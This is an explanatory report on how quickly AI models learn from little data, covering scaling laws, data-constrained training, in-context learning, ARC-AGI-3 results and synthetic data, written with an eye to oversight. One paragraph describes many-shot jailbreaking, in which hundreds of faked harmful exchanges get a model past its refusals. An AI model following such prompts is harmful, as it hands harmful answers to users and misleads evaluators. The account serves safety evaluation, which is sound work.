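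Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could match Chinchilla with a data penalty of about 0.157, which would require about 190 billion tokens. That is far less than Chinchilla used, but still 700 times what a person takes in by adulthood.

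The calculation assumes that developers split their compute in the best way for training, and they no longer do. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so companies train small models for much longer than the formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times. The size penalty dominates in such a model, and an infinitely large replacement would save much more data:

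*D*/*D*′ = (1 + (β/α) × 100^β)^(1/β)

The saving is about 140-fold with the original constants and 180-fold with the corrected ones. Patel's factor of ten therefore understates how much data a larger size could save for the models companies sell, although much of the extra saving would come only from reversing their decision to keep models small. If models need 40,000 to 750,000 times as much text as people, a 180-fold saving would still leave people about 200 to 4,000 times as efficient.

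Another doubt concerns the form of the equation. It adds the two penalties together, as if the value of more data had nothing to do with the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this goes wrong when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*, which ties the effects of size and data together:

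*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

On two large sets of training runs, the new law cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It makes little difference to Patel's argument, because two models have the same loss whenever the expressions inside the brackets are equal, so *k* drops out and the formula for the saving does not change. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to their two full sets of runs, the saving from an infinitely large model is a factor of between 2.7 and 7.7.

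The more serious weakness is that nobody has tested any of these equations at the brain's ratio of data to size. A person has about one token of language for every 370,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the equation described them badly. Those runs had the least data for their model size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of those models did far worse than others that used similar amounts of compute, so making an ordinary network huge is not enough to make it learn efficiently.

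A huge network might close the gap, however, if it were trained differently. *Catapulting* proposes that the brain is an enormous network that learns from a small, varied set of data in unusually large steps, doing poorly for a long time before it settles on a solution that generalises well. The proposed test is to train models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. *Catapulting* calls its proposal "unlikely". If the proposal were right, though, the company that discovered this would probably already have the computers to train such a model, and would need hardly any new data.

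### Twelvefold from text, less than fourfold from recipes

Patel suspects that training has not become much more efficient in recent years and that developers have mostly found more and better data. His evidence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is indirect. He cites a finding that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and reasons that rivals can copy data by querying a public model but cannot copy training tricks that way. This is suggestive, but developers who are behind can also catch up by hiring people and reading papers.

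Patel and Han tested the idea directly. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model (the network design, learning algorithm and all the settings) and a text corpus that researchers had released in the same year. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to the open model OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the text that helps models most.

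Patel and Han then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and corpora, such as a 2019 recipe with a 2025 corpus. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever corpus resembled it, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. From these scores they worked out how much each improvement reduced the compute needed to reach the same result. At their largest compute budget, 10^19 elementary calculations, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped even with an old corpus.

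These are savings in compute, but they translate roughly into savings in data. If model size and training data should grow in proportion, as the Chinchilla researchers found, then a recipe that needs 3.7 times less compute needs about 1.9 times fewer tokens and parameters. By this estimate, six years of published research made the learner itself about twice as efficient with data. At that pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take sixty years.

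Several things make that projection too gloomy, or too comforting, depending on one's point of view. The experiment was tiny. Split optimally, 10^19 calculations would train a model with about 290 million parameters on six billion tokens, and Chinchilla used about 60,000 times as much compute. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. Patel and Han also think better recipes are valuable mainly because they let developers train enormous models without the process breaking down, a benefit that no small experiment can detect. The test scores are noisier than loss, although repeated runs helped. The experiment covers only pretraining with published methods, and it ends before the unusually fast fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI reported for 2026.

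The split between data and recipes matters to overseers because data can get better without getting larger. Much of the twelvefold gain came from filtering, which a company can do privately to text it already has. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do this kind of work well, since they can try out a filter, train a small model and see whether the model improves. Slow past progress in recipes might therefore be a poor guide to the pace of progress over the next few years, even if nobody finds a better learning algorithm.

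### A childhood's worth of text and unlimited compute

It is also not clear that developers tried very hard to save data in those six years. Text was plentiful and compute was expensive, so it made sense to train on fresh text and use it only once. Text is now becoming scarcer relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

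Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could do with a fixed supply of text and as much compute as it could use. They chose 200 million tokens, which happens to be close to what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. The obvious approach, training a bigger model on the same text many times, helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and their predictions on new text got worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

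Strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder, solved this. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, bigger models were reliably better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result without it.

Training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions worked better still. The models start from different random parameters and train on the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each beat the limit that Kim and colleagues had calculated for a single model of infinite size. They estimate that the loss would be 3.17 with infinitely many models of infinite size.

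The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that figure. This estimate is extrapolated from several fitted curves, but the models Kim and colleagues actually trained did nearly as well. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the usual method would get from 3.75 times the data. Kim and colleagues also used eight models to generate text, trained a single small model on it together with the original text, and kept 83% of the benefit.

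Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving for further training on mathematics. Eight copies of a three-billion-parameter model, each trained repeatedly on four billion tokens, together averaged 40.6% on three maths tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The paper counts this as a 17.5-fold saving, which seems generous because the model with the full dataset used the old, larger training batches. Switching to smaller batches had by itself raised the score on the four billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

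In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, to keep them from relying too heavily on accidental details. Adding this method to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that having too little text hurts larger models more, an effect that the additive Chinchilla law cannot represent.

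Their models still have far to go. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 100 million tokens, about six and a half years of language at Patel's rate. It answered yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same model without the hidden tokens scored 45%, so the paper's biggest improvement, ten points, took it from below chance to slightly above.

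A fivefold saving closes very little of a gap that is at least 40,000-fold. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the old and new methods improve with data at almost the same rate. If that continues, the better method will always behave like the old one with about five times the text, so *g*(*d*) is about 5*d* in the notation of Tucker and colleagues. Patel believes that people are on a different curve altogether, and none of the methods in these experiments moves a network onto it.

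Still, one project used simple, well-known techniques and reduced the data needed by more than the factor of two that six years of better training recipes seem to have brought. Nobody knows how well this would hold up with trillions of tokens. Training several frontier models instead of one would also be extremely expensive, but a company running short of text would have a strong reason to try it.

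### Five attempts and no tools

These studies measure what happens in training, whereas overseers mostly see finished models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of what models can do: an index that combines many tests, a set of mathematics problems, and the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. The best explanation was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped when these models arrived, and the models then improved two to three times as fast as others.

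The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training has not concentrated on conditions like these, which would explain why the recent gains did not carry over.

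This is roughly what we would expect if models have improved through more practice without becoming much better at learning from little data. But the evidence is thin. Scores on WeirdML V2 kept rising at a steady rate, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. A test with five attempts also measures both how quickly a model learns and how well it uses what it already knows.

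The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that other fields may not have sped up in the same way. Breaking into software is similar to programming, so overseers should not expect the slower pace on WeirdML V2 to apply to it.

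## In-context learning: picking up skills without further training

A model can also get better at a task while working on it, through in-context learning. This requires no new dataset or training run, so it mostly avoids the delays of gathering experience. If a model can pick up a dangerous skill this way, overseers may have no more warning time than the length of a conversation.

### How a fixed network picks up a pattern

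A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. For each position, the model computes a query, which works like a search request, and compares it with the keys of earlier positions, which work like labels. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier position's content the model copies to the current one.

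*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces one way this produces learning. Suppose a document mentions a person with the made-up name Velkin Dorr, and "Velkin" appears again a page later. When the model first read the name, one attention step recorded at "Dorr" that the previous word was "Velkin". At the second "Velkin", another step finds that record and makes "Dorr" a more likely next word. The model has learned a name that was not in its training data.

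The model can do more than copy names, because the match can depend on meaning as well as spelling. If the input lists English words with their translations into an invented language, the model can match a new English word to the earlier ones because it also needs a translation, and then apply the same relation to it. Extra examples help by ruling out wrong guesses. For instance, "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two, but of these only doubling also fits "3 → 6".

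Olsson and colleagues found that this copying circuit forms quite suddenly, early in training, just as models start to make much better use of their input. In small models, removing the circuit weakened this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the circuit and the ability appeared together.

### Is it training in disguise?

Some researchers think that attention does more than match patterns, and that it carries out a small training run inside the network. The argument is easiest to follow for a simple task. Each example pairs a list of numbers *x*ᵢ with an answer *y*ᵢ, and the learner has to find weights *w* that make *w* · *x*ᵢ close to *y*ᵢ. Ordinary training would use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of size η gives

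*w* = η × Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

so the prediction for a new case *x* is

*w* · *x* = η × Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

This adds up the known answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new case. A simplified attention layer can do the same calculation, using the new case as the query, the examples as keys and their answers as the content to copy. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small networks on problems like this one and found that the networks had learned a very similar calculation.

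It is doubtful that real language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the small networks were trained only on such problems, while language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. In a model with seven billion parameters, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the answers in different ways. For example, a single gradient step over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers often depend on which example came last.

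Test-time training removes the ambiguity, because it temporarily changes the model's parameters for each problem. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues applied it in 2024 to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each puzzle, they hid one pair, had the model predict it from the others, and repeated this for each pair. They created more examples by rotating and reflecting the grids. They then trained a small set of extra parameters on these examples, had the model answer the puzzle, and started afresh for the next one. A model with eight billion parameters reached 53% on the public validation puzzles, and the method raised accuracy up to sixfold on some puzzle sets.

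The method soon spread. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes the puzzles and runs yearly contests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that test-time training reached 53.5% on the private version of the puzzles in 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning team of 2025 scored 24% with a four-billion-parameter model by combining test-time training with synthetic data. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry a year later scored 91.25%, and credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. All the winning programs are open source and run offline, so anyone with suitable hardware can use them without a company seeing them do it.

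### One grammar book

The best-known experiment on learning from a single document used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models material from a grammar, a word list and a set of translated sentences, and had one person learn from the same sources. The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters each shared with a reference translation.

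| | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Those models could read only extracts of the grammar at a time. In 2024 Google gave a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the entire grammar, the word list and the sentences in its input, and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

Later the same year, Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested models' apparent ability to learn a language by reading about it. They separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. Models of the time were apparently poor at turning stated rules into skills. That offers overseers some comfort, because many dangerous techniques have a published theory but few published worked examples.

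Examples can be very effective in large numbers. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of them. In one test they swapped the labels on financial news so that, for instance, the model had to call negative stories "neutral". The model did badly with a few examples, because its training biased it towards the usual meanings, but with hundreds it came close to its accuracy with the normal labels.

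Researchers at Anthropic found the same pattern in an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. They filled a model's input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a harmful question for the model to answer. Five exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The model could already answer such questions, so this was not a new skill. But an evaluator who had tried only short inputs would have concluded that the model reliably refused.

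### Games without rules

Unlike Kalamang, which came with a textbook, ARC-AGI-3 has no instructions. The foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. The player must work out by playing what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

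Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It published 25 games as a demonstration and held back 110 harder ones for testing, half for commercial models and half for the foundation's contest.

Scores depend on economy of action. An action is one move in the game, and a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. If a typical successful player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

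*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last contributes a third. The foundation stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level.

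Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error, which RL usually relies on to learn. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, and the two are close within a game because each action gives the player one more piece of experience. The score therefore measures sample efficiency more closely than most tests do, although it leaves out everything the model learned before the game began.

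### From half a percent to 79%

People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would score about the same if it matched people on the first level of four five-level games and failed every other level across all 55 games.

The table combines results from the foundation's report, ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-setup scores for November come from *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), both by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

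| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two score columns differ because of memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the other setup for GPT-6 Astra, the model's hidden reasoning also carries over between moves, and the software condenses older material when the input gets too long. The dispute began in July, when OpenAI turned on these two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model then solved all six levels of a game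 in which no frontier model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard method so that companies can be compared fairly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

When its reasoning was carried over, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer on the public games, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to use about as many actions as people do.

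This efficiency is expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience because it used more compute to reason. Overseers should expect the same tradeoff wherever real attempts are slow or conspicuous, because a system that can plan in private needs fewer attempts.

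The games are deterministic and have clear goals, and ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by how GPT-6 Astra builds explicit models of the games, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of puzzles in the style of a test, and the test's designers believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning without having been given it. If this also happened with ARC-AGI-3 after March, some of the climb came from ordinary practice. The test games differ a good deal from the published ones, which limits the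 benefit of such practice, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

Either way, the scores gave little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% in July was the first result that looked like more than luck on easy levels, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard setup 55 days later.

### Absent at the test, present in use

Overseers mostly evaluate a model when its developer has finished training it. In-context learning happens afterwards and does not prompt another evaluation. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so in the company's records it is still the same model that passed the original evaluation.

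Suppose evaluators find that a model cannot interfere with an industrial controller because the internet has almost no information about that product. A user who has the manufacturer's manuals and a few recorded sessions could include them in the input, and the model might then work out how to interfere with the controller. The evaluators' finding would have been correct when they made it, but it would tell them little about what this user can do with the model.

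Even without new documents, the software around a model can greatly improve its performance. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a program called Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as working code, check the code against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), they report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the standard setup. They reran games with weak results at a higher setting and kept the better result, and the public games are the easier ones. Still, none of this changed the model's parameters, and an evaluator using the standard setup would have seen a model that could hardly play the games.

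Such gains do not always carry over. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a specially built program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0% with the same program. Users have to find the right setup, and evaluators have the same chance to look for it before users do.

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger version of the point in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a future kind of AI to learn continually, as people do, and argues that its capabilities would be hard to determine by testing, because it might fail to understand something during the test and figure it out later. His argument isn't about language models, which he doesn't expect to get that far. But a model that can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person already has a limited form of the property he describes.

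Evaluators could respond by measuring how quickly a model learns, as well as what it can already do. They could give it manuals for equipment it has never encountered, or let it explore an unfamiliar network, and record how far it gets per hour or per document. If a model learns quickly in several such trials, evaluators should be less reassured when it lacks a particular skill. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators have to guess which materials future users will give the model.

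In-context learning leaves a record, because everything the model learned from is in its input, which an operator who keeps the logs can read. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games were detailed enough for ARC Prize to follow its plans, though the model wrote them in its own shorthand. But the more capable setup was harder for outsiders to inspect, because ARC Prize could not see the hidden reasoning that raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

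### What an input cannot hold

Those who think slow learning still protects people can reasonably reply that in-context learning is quick only because pretraining was slow. The model learned its copying circuit, its general idea of a rule and its habit of testing guesses from trillions of tokens. A model with random parameters learns nothing from a grammar book. On this view, a model can combine skills it already has, but it still needs data to learn a truly new one, and collecting that data gives overseers their warning.

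Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought uses the transformer, the network design behind today's models, as an example. Models understand it because their training data includes a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, not because of the paper that introduced it. If an AI invented something equally important, a handful of papers about it would not teach the next model to use it well. Davidson expects this to slow automated research, though he lists better in-context learning among the ways around it.

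*ARC-AGI-3* made a similar argument in the spring of 2026, that a model's ability to reason depends on how much it knows about the field, whereas a person's does not. The later scores weaken that claim, since the games were meant to require almost no knowledge. Robotics offers some evidence against it too. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built specifically for robots. This suggests that pretraining can help with skills quite far from text, though general training may have prepared the model for these tasks, so the result doesn't show that it learned them from its input.

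The reply is weakest for attacks on software, because a pretrained model often lacks only the details of one target, and those fit easily into an input.

Context length also limits in-context learning. GPT-6.2 accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to the Chinese technology site 极客公园 in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). That is about 690,000 words, or what a person hears and reads in about three weeks at Patel's rate, and less than a ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Three weeks is long enough to learn a game, a program or the basics of a language, but an apprenticeship takes longer.

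The other limit is that whatever the model learned disappears when the session ends. This matters less because the model can write things down. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added programs for handling combat, for dealing with moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. Files like these outlast the session, and a user can give them to a thousand new copies of the model at once.

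### Memory that outlasts the session

Persistent memory would weaken both limits, and by late 2026 the simplest kind was common. OpenAI's ChatGPT has saved facts about its users since 2024 and has drawn on their past conversations since 2025. Anthropic gave Claude a similar feature, also in 2025. These systems store text and add the relevant parts to later inputs, so the model still learns only from its input but no longer has to start each conversation from nothing.

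Developers can change every copy's behaviour the same way, by putting standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of each conversation. Mowshowitz reports that a user who specialises in extracting system prompts published one for Claude Fable 5.2 that is 950,000 characters long, about the length of two novels. A company could add a method or a set of worked examples to its system prompt in an afternoon, and every copy would have it without any training.

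An overseer can inspect stored text by reading a memory file, comparing it with last week's, or deleting it and testing the model again. Full continual learning would instead write new knowledge into the model's parameters. Input length would no longer limit how much the model could learn, and skills could build on one another for months. Copies could also pool what they learned, as AlphaStar's did. The model in use would then drift away from the one evaluators had tested, and nobody could read the parameters to see what had changed.

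By late 2026, the large commercial models still ran on fixed weights between releases, and the model that edited its own weights within a conversation was a research demonstration. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material. Another is that a system that learns from its users can also learn from malicious ones.

The nearest commercial equivalent is very frequent retraining. In 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor said it released a new version of the model that suggests a programmer's next edit about every two hours, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one. That model does one narrow job, and every update is an ordinary training run that the company starts and could stop. But no outside evaluator could examine a new version of a general model every two hours, so a company that updated one this often would have to automate the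 tests or release most versions untested.

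## Synthetic data: replacing collected data with generated data

A skill that does not fit into a model's input has to be trained into its parameters, which takes data. A model can generate some of this data, so a company does not have to collect all of it. Collecting data from people requires hiring and contracts, and often takes months. Generating it takes mainly compute, so overseers may have less warning time and see fewer signs that the company is training the skill.

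### Generate, check, mix, train

First, a model generates material, such as rewritten articles, maths problems with solutions, or step-by-step records of an office task. A program, a person or another model then checks the material and discards what is bad. The developer mixes the rest with human data and trains a new model on the mixture. If the new model is better than the old one, it can write better material for the next round.

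It may seem that a model cannot learn anything this way, since it only reads back what it could already write. But the check adds something the model lacked. Suppose a model gets a kind of problem right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

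If the model is right 5% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, then 83% of the accepted answers are right. The next model therefore trains on much better answers than the old one usually gave. If the checker instead accepts 20% of wrong answers, only 20% of the accepted answers are right.

The method therefore works best where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and it depends on good checkers, which are hard to build. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on training-data companies, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of the software-repair test, after a review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems checked.

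Generated data can be useful even when many of its answers are wrong. In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes training an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 26.7% to 50%, although about half of the answers in the training set were wrong. Yang concludes that the model could already reason and only learned to write its reasoning out. If so, training on generated data can bring out a hidden ability in less than half an hour, but the experiment doesn't show that it can create a new one.

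### What related documents have in common

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, but many documents are related, such as a research paper and the program that implements it, or a novel and its screenplay. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use these relations without help from a stronger model.

The researchers first searched a collection of web text for pairs of documents on similar subjects and removed near-copies. They then took a model they had pretrained on the same text and trained it to write the second document of each pair from the first. Finally, they gave it random documents from the collection and had it write a new related document for each. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans, and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

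Yang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of the ideas that documents share. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how likely a document *d* is on its own. To write *d*₂ from *d*₁, the model has to learn

*P*(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = Σ *P*(*d*₂ | *c*) × *P*(*c* | *d*₁)

where the sum runs over every idea *c* that might lie behind both documents. In other words, the model has to work out what the first document is about and then write something else about it. The documents it writes pass on what it learned about these connections.

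In the largest runs, each model trained on a trillion tokens. The baseline model read 50 billion distinct tokens of human text 20 times. A second model had the same human text but spent part of its training on generated text instead of repeating it further. A third, which the researchers called the oracle, had all the human text they could supply. The table gives average scores on six question-answering tests. The results for the larger model come from Yang's dissertation.

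| Parameters and training length | Score with repeated text | Gain from generated text | Gain from much more human text | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 48% |
| 6 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

The dissertation is generous in saying that generated text closed up to 60% of the gap to a model with 20 times as much distinct text. In the trillion-token runs, the oracle had 482 billion distinct tokens, about ten times as many as the other models, although a separate test suggested that reading text twice is nearly as good as having twice as much. Almost half of the larger model's gain came from a single test, and without that test the share of the gap closed falls to 49%. On the plainer measure of how well the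 model predicted unseen web text, generated text recovered only 29% of the oracle's improvement.

Still, the method quickly got something useful out of text that the baseline had almost exhausted. For the smaller model's trillion-token run, Yang and colleagues generated 125 billion tokens in 4,200 hours of chip time. A thousand chips would generate them in a little over four hours. At Patel's rate, those tokens equal the language that 460 people together take in by adulthood.

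### Grids with a hidden rule

Generated data does not have to contain words. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, prepared language models by training them on patterns on a grid. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. Here the grid was 12 by 12, each cell had ten possible states, and the rule for each sequence was a small neural network with its own random parameters. The researchers compressed each sequence with an ordinary file-compression program and kept only those that stayed above half their original size, which removed the most repetitive ones.

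The model was first trained to predict how each grid would develop, and then went through ordinary pretraining on text. With 164 million tokens of grid data, its final perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 4 to 6% lower than that of a model trained only on text. It also reached the text-only model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. For the largest model, which trained on 98 billion tokens of text, a 1.6-fold speed-up means that about 61 billion tokens would have been enough.

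Training first on grids also worked better than training first on ten times as much text. Compared with a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, the grid-trained model ended with 5% lower perplexity and learned 1.4 times as fast. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model early in training can predict text from shallow clues, such as which words often occur together. A grid offers no such clues, so the model has to infer the hidden rule from the sequence itself. After grid training, the model also had 22 times as many attention units that look for earlier matches as a network with random parameters. These units are a key part of the copying circuit behind in-context learning.

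The comparison is slightly unfair to text, because all the models later trained on billions of tokens of text, so a little more beforehand could not help much. The effects on reasoning were also modest. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share of school maths problems that the model solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and its programming scores did not improve significantly. In most versions, adding more grid data stopped helping after a point, and nobody has tried the method with trillions of tokens of text. But the experiment does show that computer-generated patterns, which cost almost nothing to produce, can give a model some of what it gets from text.

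### Copies of copies

If models keep learning from other models' output, their mistakes could build up, a problem researchers call model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of stories to train the next model, for several rounds. When each new collection replaced the previous one, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth round a story included the words "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new collection to them, the models stayed as good or improved slightly.

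Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for simple linear models. Let *e* be the error that comes from fitting a model once. If each dataset replaces the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *e*, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is at most

*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.65*e*. By round *i*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/*i*². Simply generating more does not achieve this. If the developer throws away the original data but makes each synthetic dataset larger than the last, the terms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

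These language models were tiny, with at most 125 million parameters, and even the original stories came from OpenAI's models. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, quality fell slowly even when the data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic data can be worse than one trained on real data alone.

Other work finds that the proportion of synthetic data matters. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of their data was synthetic. Above 30%, performance fell by 8 to 15%, most of all in mathematics and code. Larger models tolerated about twice the proportion that smaller ones did. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*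 (2026) starts from a more pessimistic theoretical claim that even a small share of synthetic data can limit performance, however much more data is added.

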